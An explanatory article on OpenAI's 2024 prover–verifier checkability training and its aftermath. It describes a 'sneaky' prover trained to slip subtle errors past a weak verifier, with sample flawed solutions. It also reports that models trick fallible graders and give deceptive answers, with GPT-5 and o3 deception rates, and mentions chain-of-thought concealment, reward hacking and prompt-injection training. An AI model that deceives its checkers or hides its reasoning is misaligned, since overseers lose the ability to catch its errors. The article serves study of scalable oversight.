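# What became of prover–verifier checkability training after OpenAI's 2024 results

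## Background: checkable answers and the team that worked on them

Checkability training trains a large language model to write solutions that a much weaker model can check. OpenAI published the method in July 2024 in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which tested it on grade-school maths problems. People also found the resulting solutions easier to check, though the model solved fewer problems than one trained for correct answers alone. No developer appears to have disclosed training a released model this way. Parts of the method survive separately. Developers use trained verifiers as a source of reward, and many reasoning models keep their working separate from the answer that users read.

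### Reasoning text, rewards and checkers

A language model often does better on a maths problem if it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the company's plain-language account of the work, gives a short example. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The chain of thought is 3 × 3 = 9, then 5 × 9 = 45, and the final answer, the father's age, is 45.

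In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a grader gives each attempt a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For maths, the simplest grader is a program that gives 1 if the final answer matches a known correct one and 0 otherwise. Because it checks only the final answer, a chain of thought that reaches 45 by several redundant routes, in a style nobody can follow, gets the same reward as the two tidy lines above. The reward does nothing to keep the steps readable, and Kirchner and colleagues found that they became unreadable with enough training.

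The property that was lost is legibility, which is how easily a person or a weaker model can tell whether a solution is correct. Kirchner and colleagues compare it to the written opinion a court publishes with its decision. They distinguish it from explainability, which concerns how the model arrived at its answer. A legible solution lets a reader establish that 45 is right, even if the model found 45 in a completely different way.

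To train for legibility, OpenAI used two models. The prover writes the solution, and training rewards it for getting that solution accepted. The verifier reads the problem and the proposed solution and gives a score for how likely the solution is to be correct. Checkability is the formal version of legibility for such a pair, and it has two halves:

- Completeness: the prover, when it has the job of helping, writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them.
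- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover from the same family of models can write.

Either half is worthless alone. A verifier that accepts everything never turns away a correct solution, and a verifier that rejects everything never lets an error through. (Neural networks won't meet either condition perfectly, so in practice Kirchner and colleagues looked for high acceptance of correct solutions and few false acceptances under a limited set of attacks.)

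The training is meant to make answers legible to people, but it uses a small model as the checker. One reason is that reinforcement learning needs far more scores than human graders could supply. A small model also lets experimenters vary the gap in computing power between prover and verifier and see how this affects legibility.

The safety argument is an analogy. If models become more capable than the people who check them, those people will stand to the models roughly as a small model now stands to a large one, so a method that makes a large model's work checkable by a small one might help people too. The analogy may not hold, because small language models and people make different mistakes. A person may see at once that a father can't be younger than his daughter but get lost in ten lines of algebra, and a small model won't necessarily have trouble in the same places. Kirchner and colleagues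 tested whether the method also helped people, and they describe their positive result as surprising.

### The game from 2021

The idea comes from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. An interactive proof is an exchange between a powerful but untrusted prover and a trustworthy verifier with little computing power. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this exchange into a game between two neural networks.

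Their game covers problems with a yes-or-no answer. The verifier receives the problem *x* and a message *z* from the prover, and assigns a probability *p* to each possible answer. Each network trains to make its own loss small:

- Verifier's loss: −log *p*(correct answer | *x*, *z*)
- Prover's loss: −log *p*(yes | *x*, *z*), whatever the correct answer is

The two losses agree when the correct answer is yes, so the prover does best by sending a helpful message, but they conflict when the correct answer is no, and the prover then does best by sending the most misleading message available. A verifier trained against both kinds of message can rely only on what it can check itself.

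Much of the theory concerns who commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, the verifier can adapt to whatever the prover has chosen and do at least as well as guessing, so the prover's best strategy is to send messages that contain no information. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone". If the verifier sees the particular problem before it settles on a strategy, it can choose to always give that problem's answer, and no checking develops.

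Anil and colleagues proved that when the verifier commits first, before the problem arrives, the game's equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. If both networks choose at once, every such protocol is still an equilibrium, but so are some useless arrangements, such as a verifier that ignores the prover. OpenAI's 2024 version kept the verifier-first order.

The experiments were tiny. In one, each image was a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue squares containing a single plus sign, and the verifier had to decide whether the plus was blue. It could process only part of the image, and the prover's message indicated where to look. After training, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and kept optimising the prover against it. The verifier's precision, the share of its yes answers that were right, was 1.0. It was still 0.99 when they dropped the prover and optimised the messages directly.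 A second verifier, trained only with a cooperative prover, had a precision of 0 on both tests.

This result strongly favours training against an adversary, but the task has a ready-made certificate. The verifier only has to look at the given coordinates to see whether there is a blue plus, whereas a written solution to a maths problem has no single spot to inspect.

It also has no "yes" for the prover to argue for. Kirchner and colleagues had the verifier judge a written solution instead of the problem itself, and they explicitly instructed the prover to play one of two roles. In the helpful role it writes convincing correct solutions, and in the sneaky role it writes convincing incorrect ones. These roles correspond to the two situations Anil's single prover met by chance, depending on whether the true answer was yes or no.

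### Alignment taxes

Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy their method gives up a "legibility tax". The phrase adapts "alignment tax", a term for what developers give up to make an AI system behave as people intend. Wiktionary's entry traces that term to a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano. Jan Leike, who later co-wrote the 2024 paper, separates three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022): performance taxes (the aligned model does worse at something), development taxes (staff time, computing and human feedback) and time-to-deployment taxes (delay).

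Leike suggests measuring the performance tax in compute. If the aligned model has to attempt every task twice and keep the better attempt to match the unaligned model's score, the tax is 100 per cent. He gives a figure of 40 per cent for four attempts on a tenth of all tasks, but counting only the extra attempts, as in the first example, gives 30 per cent. Under Leike's scheme, the legibility tax is a performance tax. A developer that adopted checkability training would also incur the other two taxes, since the procedure trains two models over several rounds.

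Leike was pessimistic about whether companies would accept a performance tax. He thought even 10 per cent might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who reach a model through a programming interface can easily switch supplier. But he also gave a case in which the tax was negative. People on average preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, to those of a raw GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. A drop in maths accuracy therefore doesn't settle whether a developer would lose customers by offering checkable answers, since some customers might want them enough to accept the drop. Leike also thought a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research and don't have to compete in a market.

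All this is a reason to expect companies to be reluctant to use a method like checkability training, but it isn't evidence that any company considered and rejected it.

### The team and its members

A footnote in the 2024 paper credits the project to the "Superalignment Games team". OpenAI set up the Superalignment group in July 2023, under its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Leike, to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. According to AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the group planned to solve the alignment of such systems within four years by building a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human ability and then using it to solve the rest of the problem. Somebody would have to check the AI researcher's work, and legible output would be useful for that.

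The dates that matter are close together:

- In mid-May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned. OpenAI disbanded the group and said that other research efforts would absorb its work, as Quartz reported.
- On 17 July 2024 OpenAI announced the checkability results. The paper marks three of its six authors, Harri Edwards, Yuri Burda and Leike, as having done the work while at OpenAI. Its bibliography includes a web page that the authors consulted on 29 May, so they were still preparing the paper after the group had gone.
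- In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, and kept the model's chain of thought hidden from users. The full version followed in December.

The sequence of events does not show why any of them happened. Leike said he resigned because safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he was talking about the company's priorities in general.

Two of the six authors went to Anthropic, a rival developer. Leike co-leads its Alignment Science team, according to *Jan Leike*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, listed Jan Hendrik Kirchner among recent departures in late August 2024. The title page of Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives his affiliation as Anthropic. (This Chen is Chen Yueh-Han, not Yining Chen, who shared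 first authorship with Kirchner in 2024.) At Anthropic, Leike and Kirchner have also worked with Wen, Qiu and colleagues on a related problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they set AI agents to find ways of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

Yining Chen and Nat McAleese, who co-wrote the checkability paper, also worked on o1, whose chain of thought OpenAI hid. OpenAI's credits for the model list both under reasoning research, McAleese as a core contributor. The credits list well over a hundred people and don't connect Chen or McAleese with any particular method, so they can't show whether checkability training played a part in o1. Burda and Edwards left OpenAI, according to the paper's footnote. Goldman also lists Burda as having left, but neither source gives a destination.

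Goldman's account gives some reason to think the research line continued after the group ended. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told her that only about 16 of some 30 people working on long-term safety remained. He said some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

### Hidden reasoning, summary and answer

In the 2024 experiments, the prover's chain of thought was also the solution that the verifier scored and that people then tried to check. Kirchner and colleagues list this as a limitation, because making the chain of thought legible may have limited the prover's accuracy. They suggest training one model to reason as accurately as it can and a second to translate the result into something people can check.

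With o1 the two jobs came apart in a product. OpenAI (2024), in the system card for o1 (the safety report that accompanies a release), describes a model series that learned through large-scale reinforcement learning to reason in a chain of thought. Users don't see that text, and three different things now go loosely by the name of the model's "reasoning":

- The hidden chain of thought is the text that the model writes on the way to its answer and that the developer keeps from users.
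- The summary is a shorter text about the hidden chain of thought, which users sometimes see.
- The shown answer is what the user receives after the hidden reasoning ends. It may include worked steps of its own.

For the problem about Shawna's father, the hidden chain of thought might contain a false start and a correction. The summary might include only the fact that the model worked out Shawna's age first, which leaves little to check because the arithmetic is missing. The shown answer might include the steps 3 × 3 = 9 and 5 × 9 = 45, which a user can check line by line.

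One of these texts can be legible when the others are not. A model can show a clear answer after a chain of thought that nobody could read, or only a bare number after a readable one. Someone who reads a shown answer usually wants to know whether it is correct, while someone at the developer who reads the hidden chain of thought may be looking for signs that the model is cheating on its task. How well that second kind of reading works is called the chain of thought's monitorability. Training for one purpose might damage the other. Kirchner and colleagues warned in their paper that any optimisation pressure on the chain of thought could make a model more likely to hide its intent.

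## How the 2024 training worked and what it cost in accuracy

Kirchner and colleagues used GSM, a set of grade-school word problems with known numerical answers. They added 100,000 problems that ChatGPT had written, so that the models wouldn't run short of fresh material. The prover and the verifier both came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and both had already had a little extra training on written-out maths, including human proofs. In the main experiment, the prover's original training had taken about a thousand times as much computing power as the verifier's. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, point out that OpenAI didn't reveal the exact sizes of the models. (Kim and Lee, who work at the South Korean university KAIST, ran their own version of the training with small open models.)

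### One round of training

Before the first round, Kirchner and colleagues split the problems at random into two equal halves, one for the verifier and one for the prover, so that the two models never train on the same problem. Each round then goes like this:

1. Take the verifier's half of the problems and collect solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds, with as many correct solutions as incorrect ones. In round 0 there are no earlier provers, so the incorrect solutions are just the starting model's ordinary mistakes.
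2. Train a fresh copy of the small model to score the correct solutions above the incorrect ones.
3. Train a fresh copy of the large model on the other half of the problems. On each attempt an instruction tells it to play the helpful or the sneaky role, and its reward depends on the new verifier's score and on whether the answer is right.
4. Stop when the sneaky role's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful role's correct ones.
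5. Put some of this prover's solutions into the next verifier's training data, in place of some of the older ones.

In step 2 the verifier learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem *x*, one right and one wrong. Its loss on each pair is −log σ(*V*(*x*, right) − *V*(*x*, wrong)), where *V* is the verifier's score, which can be any number, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is about 0.69 if the two solutions get equal scores and about 0.13 if the right one scores 2 points higher. Because only the difference matters, the verifier could add 50 to every score for a problem without changing this loss. A small extra penalty on large scores prevents this.

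In step 3, one model plays both roles, with the same weights but a different instruction for each. The instruction for the sneaky role describes a "dishonest mode" in which the model should include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid, and will get negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious.

Both models return to their initial weights at the start of each round, and only the data carries over. The verifier in round 3 therefore differs from the one in round 1 only in the solutions it has trained on. Those solutions include the tricks that worked on earlier verifiers, so the prover has to find new ones.

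OpenAI's published sample solutions to the problem about Shawna's father give an idea of how the tricks changed. The correct answer is 45. A sneaky solution from round 1 sets up the problem correctly but miscalculates 5 × 9 as 36, an error that a checker could catch by redoing the arithmetic. That check would miss the error in a round 3 solution, which multiplies correctly but calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 instead of 3 × 3 = 9, making her father 75.

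### The reward

The prover's reward has to combine the verifier's score with whether the solution fits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky). The version that worked best is the Signed Relative Convincingness reward, or SRC. The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem in one role, and the training program subtracts the batch's average verifier score from each score. The reward then depends on this centred score, *V*′:

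- If *V*′ is above 0 and the solution fits the role, the reward is *V*′.
- If *V*′ is above 0 and the solution doesn't fit the role, the reward is −*V*′.
- If *V*′ is 0 or below, the reward is −1, whether or not the solution fits the role.

Suppose the prover writes four solutions with verifier scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which average 0.5, and only the highest-scoring one is wrong. The table gives the SRC rewards for both roles. The last column gives the helpful role's reward under Correctness-Gated Convincingness (CGC), an alternative that Kirchner and colleagues also tried.

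| Solution | Verifier score | Centred score | SRC, helpful role | SRC, sneaky role | CGC, helpful role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 | −2 |
| B (right) | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| C (right) | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| D (right) | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, C and D are correct but still get −1, because the verifier scored them below average. They would get −1 even if all four solutions were correct. If B had been wrong too, it would have got −0.5, a smaller penalty than C and D got. The reward can therefore push the model away from correct reasoning that the verifier scores low, which is one way the training could reduce accuracy.

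Kirchner and colleagues deliberately put convincingness before fitting the role, and they found that this helped the training converge. CGC puts fitting the role first. A solution that fits the role gets its plain verifier score, and any other gets a fixed −2, so every correct solution in the table does better than the wrong one. CGC worked worse, even though its rule seems more sensible. The sneaky prover didn't consistently need more training to fool each new verifier. The amount it needed fell from round 1 to round 3 and began to rise only from round 5.

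The researchers think this happened because the two roles quickly settle into different styles under CGC. If nearly all correct solutions come from the helpful role in one style and nearly all incorrect ones come from the sneaky role in another, a verifier can classify solutions by style without learning to check them. To test this, the researchers trained a very small model to guess which role had written a solution. Under CGC, its guesses were accurate throughout training. Under SRC, they were almost perfect by the end of the first round but no better than chance by the last. These results fit the explanation well. However, the researchers acknowledge that they may have tuned CGC badly, and they never showed its solutions to people.

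### What Theorem 1 covers

The theory behind the method uses a verifier *v* that gives every solution a score between 0 and 1. The two halves of checkability then have exact definitions:

- Completeness: there is a helpful prover *h* such that, for every problem *x*, *h*(*x*) is correct and *v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every prover *s* and every problem *x*, if *s*(*x*) is incorrect, then *v*(*x*, *s*(*x*)) = 0.

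In Theorem 1, Kirchner and colleagues consider a game in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the two prover roles respond as well as they can. They proved that a verifier and a helpful prover meet both conditions exactly when they are part of an equilibrium of this game, where no player can do better by changing strategy.

The harder direction of the proof shows that equilibrium implies checkability. A verifier that makes no errors is possible, so at equilibrium the verifier makes none. The helpful prover always answers correctly, because it could get a higher reward by replacing any wrong answer with a right one. The verifier accepts all of the helpful prover's correct solutions, since rejecting one would be an error. No incorrect solution can score above 0, because the sneaky prover would switch to it and the verifier would then be making an error.

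The theorem's conclusion follows almost entirely from the assumption that an error-free verifier is possible. Kim and Lee, who prove a similar theorem, make this step explicit and identify the verifier as a perfect classifier. But a perfect classifier could solve the problems without a prover's help, by scoring one solution for each possible answer. The method is meant for verifiers too weak to do this, yet the theorem doesn't limit the verifier's computing power.

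The theorem's other assumptions also differ greatly from the experimental setup. Each prover can be any fixed rule that assigns one solution to each problem, whereas a language model samples its solutions partly at random. The theorem also requires a reward that scores any solution that fits the prover's role above any solution that doesn't. SRC breaks that condition, as solutions C and D show. CGC satisfies it, apart from a mismatch in the range of scores. So the theorem comes closer to describing CGC, which worked badly, than SRC, which worked well. These gaps don't make the experimental results wrong, but they mean the theory gives those results little support.

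The dependence on fixed rules may also matter. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) studied the 2021 yes-or-no game that OpenAI adapted, in which one prover sends one message. They showed that without the theory's restrictions on the players' strategies, an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system. They consider this a weakness of the 2024 work, which used only that type of exchange. Their proof casts doubt on Theorem 1 but doesn't refute it, because it covers the yes-or-no game and not the version with helpful and sneaky roles.

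Kim and Lee also object to the definition of completeness, because it requires the helpful prover to get every problem right, which confuses being correct with being checkable. A model might solve eight problems out of ten and write a convincing solution to each of the eight. It would fail the 2024 definition because of the other two, but pass Kim and Lee's, which requires only that the verifier accept the correct solutions. Their version seems closer to what people want from a checkable answer, and it lets developers work on accuracy and checkability separately.

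### Accuracy and legibility in the experiments

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover for correct answers alone. Its accuracy rose a long way, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became unreadable. (At about 8,000 training steps accuracy dropped sharply, because the solutions had reached the maximum length.)

Kirchner and colleagues then hired 75 contractors to check solutions, allowing them at most 45 seconds per solution. The contractors had to judge the whole solution and not just its final answer, without a calculator or scratch paper, and nobody told them whether they were right. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. The study produced 15,983 judgements, a little over 200 per person. They left out four contractors who did no better than chance.

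The contractors could reliably judge the starting model's solutions, but they were slower and less accurate with solutions from the model trained only for correctness. By OpenAI's count, they made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. That figure doesn't compare the correctness-trained model with a checkability-trained one. Accuracy fell most on problems that the model itself often got wrong, where a reader most needs to catch mistakes. Some of the drop may be due to length alone, since a person can't finish a long solution in 45 seconds, and the instructions told contractors that they might not have time to read everything.

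During checkability training, the helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging its solutions. By the end, its solutions were easier to check than the correctness-only model's but no easier than the starting model's, which the contractors had judged about as well. The prover was also solving substantially more problems than the starting model.

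According to OpenAI, training for checkability improved the model's accuracy by half as much as training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee read the final accuracies as 60 per cent and 80 per cent respectively. If both statements are right, the starting model solved about 40 per cent of the problems. By their figures, the checkability-trained model gets twice as many problems wrong as the model trained for correctness alone.

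*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* suggests expressing this kind of loss as extra computing. If the 60-per-cent model tried every problem twice, its failures were independent, and the verifier always picked a correct attempt when there was one, it would solve 84 per cent. Doubling the computing, a tax of 100 per cent, would then slightly more than make up the loss. The real tax is probably higher, because a second attempt doesn't help with problems the model always gets wrong. Kirchner and colleagues sampled 128 solutions per problem, and in each round about a third of the problems had either all correct or all incorrect solutions.

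They also left those problems out of the human study, because they wanted both a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem. The remaining problems could therefore differ between models, which could affect the comparison somewhat in either direction.

The incorrect solutions in this study were mistakes the model made in its helpful role, when it was trying to answer correctly. The study is good evidence that people could catch such mistakes, but it did not test whether they could catch errors meant to fool them.

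The only evidence on the sneaky role comes from an earlier pilot study with ten contractors and a one-minute limit. The contractors judged sneaky solutions fairly well but got worse in later rounds, and the paper's abstract includes this decline among the main findings. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues call the study potentially flawed because practice or tiredness could have affected it. Tiredness could explain the decline, but practice can't, because it should have made the contractors better.

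Kirchner and colleagues also found evidence that doesn't depend on the pilot, by having GPT-4 rate small portions of the sneaky solutions. The worst portion of each solution kept getting low ratings in every round, but the average rating rose, so the flaws were taking up less of the text. In one late example, the model has to work out how much paint covers 1,150 square feet, at 400 square feet a gallon. It divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, and rounds up to four gallons instead of three. The rest of the solution follows correctly from that mistake, which a reader in a hurry could easily miss.

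However, another high-scoring solution from the same round treats November as having 11 days, an error few people would miss. Training pushed the prover toward errors that the small verifier missed, and a person would miss only some of these.

### The size of the verifier

Kirchner and colleagues repeated the training with verifiers of different sizes, measured by the computing power spent on their original training:

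| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | Unstable training; weak provers with poor legibility |
| One thousandth to about one sixtieth | Much the same pattern as in the main experiment |
| Equal | Strong provers with poor legibility; the verifier didn't become more robust over the rounds |

With the smallest verifier, the prover's solution to the problem about Shawna's father opens with repeated sentences about defining "useful concepts" and "useful notations", and ends with an answer of 385 dollars. Presumably a verifier that can't follow the maths scores solutions on something else, and text like this happened to score well.

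Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier's size caused each failure. A verifier that is too small may be unable to check solutions at all. One that is much like the prover may have trouble improving, because the sneaky prover can more easily simulate its mistakes and exploit them. But they can't rule out poor tuning. They mainly tuned the mix of old and new solutions in the verifier's training data. They chose the mix for the verifier at one thousandth and used it for all the others, so the size that worked was also the size they had tuned for. The human data on the equal-sized verifier also come from the pilot study.

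Within the workable range, larger verifiers were harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training separate provers solely to get wrong answers accepted. After round 0, none of these provers could fool a verifier with one hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 training steps. A verifier with one thousandth could still be fooled until round 4. One of the attacks used CGC and another rewarded only a high score, so the verifiers were resisting kinds of attack they hadn't trained against. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that the tests cover only a small part of what soundness requires, and they list other common attacks they didn't try.

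If the pattern is real, it is less certain that a method that works for a small model will also work for people. The gap between the two models has to be wide, but not too wide, and nobody knows how wide the gap would be when a person checks a very capable model.

### How firm the accuracy cost is

Several features of the training suggest that legibility need not sacrifice as much as half the accuracy gain. The prover's working had to serve as its solution, a constraint that a separate explaining model could avoid. The helpful role's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, just as the model was getting better at writing wrong answers. The paper names as a possible cause the weights that the helpful role shared with the sneaky one. The SRC reward also penalised correct but unconvincing solutions. The experiments don't separate these causes, so some of the loss may come from this design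 rather than from legibility itself.

The correctness-only model became less legible gradually, so OpenAI could have stopped its training early and had a model that was less accurate but easier to read. That model might have matched the checkability-trained one in both accuracy and legibility. Kirchner and colleagues mention early stopping but know of no principled way to choose when to stop. Without that comparison, the results show that checkability training beats correctness-only training run to its end, but not that it beats stopping that training early.

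Kim and Lee found a larger loss of accuracy when they ran the game themselves. Their prover was Meta's open model Llama-2-7b-chat, and their verifier was Alibaba's open model Qwen2-1.5B, which has about a fifth as many parameters. On 1,024 test problems, the starting model scored 9.6 per cent, a model trained for correctness scored 57.0 per cent, and the model trained with the game scored 22.3 per cent. The game therefore produced about a quarter of the gain from training for correctness, compared with half in OpenAI's experiment. As in that experiment, the helpful role's accuracy began to fall partway through a round.

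But Kim and Lee modified the training. They gave the sneaky prover the correct answer, rescaled the rewards, and used a different learning algorithm. They stopped at round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one, and they didn't test legibility on people. Their result makes it more likely that the accuracy loss is real, and it suggests that the size of the loss depends heavily on the set-up. They say the loss may also have occurred because the prover had no room to reason before it wrote its proof.

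Both experiments used GSM problems, which Kirchner and colleagues describe as relatively easy, with fairly standardised solutions. They hoped to move on to harder maths and to programming. By 2025 researchers regarded GSM8K, the standard version of the dataset, as "saturated", meaning that the best models' scores were too high to tell the models apart. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability? (2025)* reports that about 5 per cent of GSM8K questions contain errors. That is too few to explain a gap of 20 points, especially since the errors affect both models. The ease of the problems is a bigger worry. A solution that takes four lines of multiplication can be both complete and easy to read, but a long proof may have to give up one for the other, so the loss of accuracy could be much larger on hard problems. It could also be smaller, if careful writing helped the model to avoid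 mistakes.

The method also needs a known answer to every training problem. The verifier learns from solutions labeled right or wrong, and the prover's reward depends on the same labels. The training therefore can't run as it stands on problems whose answers nobody knows, which are the ones where people would most want help with checking. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that a model trained on problems with known answers would also write checkable solutions to other problems, but they used only one dataset and couldn't test this.

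## Whether any released model is known to have used it

No developer appears to have said that it used checkability training on a released model. As of 5 December 2026, OpenAI doesn't mention the method when describing training in the system cards for GPT-5, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-6 Astra. The evidence is weaker for Anthropic and Google. No disclosure from either has been found, but their system cards weren't surveyed.

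### A test for adoption

Developers use parts of the method all the time, so it matters how much of it has to be present before a model counts as a case. A strict test would require all of these:

- A verifier weaker than the prover scores the prover's solutions, and the developer retrains the verifier over several rounds.
- The prover plays both the helpful and the sneaky role.
- The prover's reward depends on convincing that verifier.
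- The developer releases the resulting model, or one built from it.
- The developer says that it did so.

The method may not work without the sneaky role. Kirchner and colleagues tried a version without roles, in which the prover's reward is the verifier's score. They call it iterative goodharting, after Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. In each round, they trained the prover until fewer than a fifth of its answers were right, then added right and wrong solutions from throughout the round to the next verifier's training data. Later verifiers generally took longer to exploit, so the retraining had some effect. But the contractors judged solutions from late rounds no more accurately than solutions from early ones. Those judgements come from the flawed pilot study, so they are only weak evidence that the roles matter for human readers.

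Without the roles, the training is also close to ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer trains a model to get high scores from a second model that imitates people's preferences. A test that ignored the roles could therefore count many chatbots as having used prover–verifier training.

The test requires a statement from the developer because nobody can recognise the method from a model's answers. In OpenAI's published samples, the starting model solves the problem about Shawna's father in two lines. After five rounds of training, the helpful prover begins by "calculating" Aliya's age, which the problem already gives, and restates each relationship before it multiplies. Many chatbots write out school maths like this, and they could have learned to do so from textbooks or people's ratings.

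A developer might also use the 2024 work internally for years without giving users a model that had learned to write checkable solutions. The training produces a robust verifier and a sneaky prover as well as a helpful prover. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky prover to make flawed work for training critique models, which point out errors in other models' output.

### What OpenAI says about its training

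The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contain the same paragraph about reasoning, except that the GPT-5 version also lists some model names. The models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, and "they can produce a long internal chain of thought before responding to the user". Training teaches them to "refine their thinking process, try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes". OpenAI's description of o1 in 2024 was just as general.

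These cards came out between August 2025 and September 2026, and OpenAI kept this paragraph the same throughout, whatever it changed in its reinforcement learning. So the paragraph would probably read the same if one of the models had gone through checkability training. OpenAI writes that its alignment improvements for GPT-6 Astra extended to "our grading during reinforcement learning", but it doesn't describe the new grading in that passage.

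OpenAI discloses more about training that targets specific kinds of bad behaviour. In the GPT-5 card, it names safe-completions, a method that trains the model to be as helpful as it can while keeping its output safe, instead of deciding whether to refuse by guessing the user's intent. It had earlier named deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about the company's written safety policies before they answer.

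The GPT-5 system card also describes a reward meant to reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI doesn't say what kind of grader produced the score, or whether that grader was weaker than the model being trained. So even when OpenAI discloses a reward, an outsider can't always tell whether it would meet the first condition of the test.

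The other reward is closer in purpose to checkability training. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders, the problem the 2024 method tries to fix by making the grader harder to fool. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead gave the reasoning model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, such as coding work without the necessary network access or questions about a missing image, and rewarded it for admitting it couldn't do them. In OpenAI's tests, 17 per cent of its responses to coding tasks were deceptive, compared with 47 per cent for the earlier model o3. When images were missing, the figures were 9 per cent and 87 per cent.

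The people who built this task know that it's impossible, so they know what an honest answer looks like. The model doesn't have to convince a weak checker. That makes the training simpler than a game with a sneaky prover, but it teaches the model to admit failure rather than to write successful solutions in a way that others can check.

The GPT-5.4 card has similar disclosures about behaviour. OpenAI trained the model to follow rules about when to ask a user for confirmation, and to undo its own changes to files without damaging the user's work. This training concerns how an agent uses a computer and has no obvious connection with legible solutions.

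The closest thing to a sneaky prover in the GPT-6 Astra card is GPT-Red, an automated attacker. OpenAI uses it for adversarial training against prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. GPT-Red tries to mislead the model, and the model learns to resist while still doing its legitimate task. On OpenAI's test of hidden instructions, the defence's success rate rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent.

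Training against GPT-Red is a contest between two models, as in the 2024 work, but the released model is in the verifier's position and learns not to be fooled. In checkability training, the released model would be the prover. GPT-Red also differs in that it writes malicious instructions instead of subtly wrong solutions and has no helpful counterpart.

The Astra card contains stronger evidence about adoption. OpenAI investigated why the model had become better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought (CoT), and reports being "fairly confident that there are no significant direct CoT grading pressures". Such pressure arises when the reward depends on what the chain of thought says. The 2024 verifier scored the prover's chain of thought, so the original form of checkability training would have put this pressure on Astra. OpenAI's statement is therefore good evidence that it didn't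 use that form, at least on a significant scale. It could still have used a variant in which the verifier reads only the answer shown to the user.

In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI says it trained its current model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to make clearer slides, spreadsheets and documents that follow professional conventions, and it describes the model's writing as more direct, with less filler. The passage doesn't mention a verifier or any other source of reward. Clear writing of this kind is also a different goal from checkability, because an investment memo can follow a bank's template perfectly and still contain a wrong growth rate that no reader would notice.

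OpenAI has also experimented with training a model to have desirable traits, including transparency in reasoning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer* (2026), researchers added a small number of conversations that tested these traits to the model's usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks for behaviors such as honesty and reward hacking (getting a high reward in an unintended way). The article mentions neither a weak verifier nor a released model.

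The same article contrasts OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's, which uses a written constitution as the main guide for training its Claude models. This description is too general to show whether Anthropic also trains for checkable answers. Anthropic is a natural place to look for the method because Leike and Kirchner both went there, but its system cards still need a closer look.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the price of readability

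The closest disclosed case of a developer making a trade-off for readability is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero, rewarding it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the right format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its chains of thought were hard to read and often mixed languages, such as English and Chinese, within a single problem. OpenAI's model trained only for correctness had become unreadable in a similar way.

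For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

- Language reward = words of the chain of thought in the target language ÷ all its words
- Total reward on reasoning tasks = accuracy reward + language reward

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and the problem is in English. A correct solution of 200 words, 180 of them English, gets 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. A correct solution that is half in Chinese gets 1.5, and a wrong solution entirely in English gets 1. The model can therefore gain by keeping to English, but with these weights it can't gain by giving up a correct answer for a wrong one.

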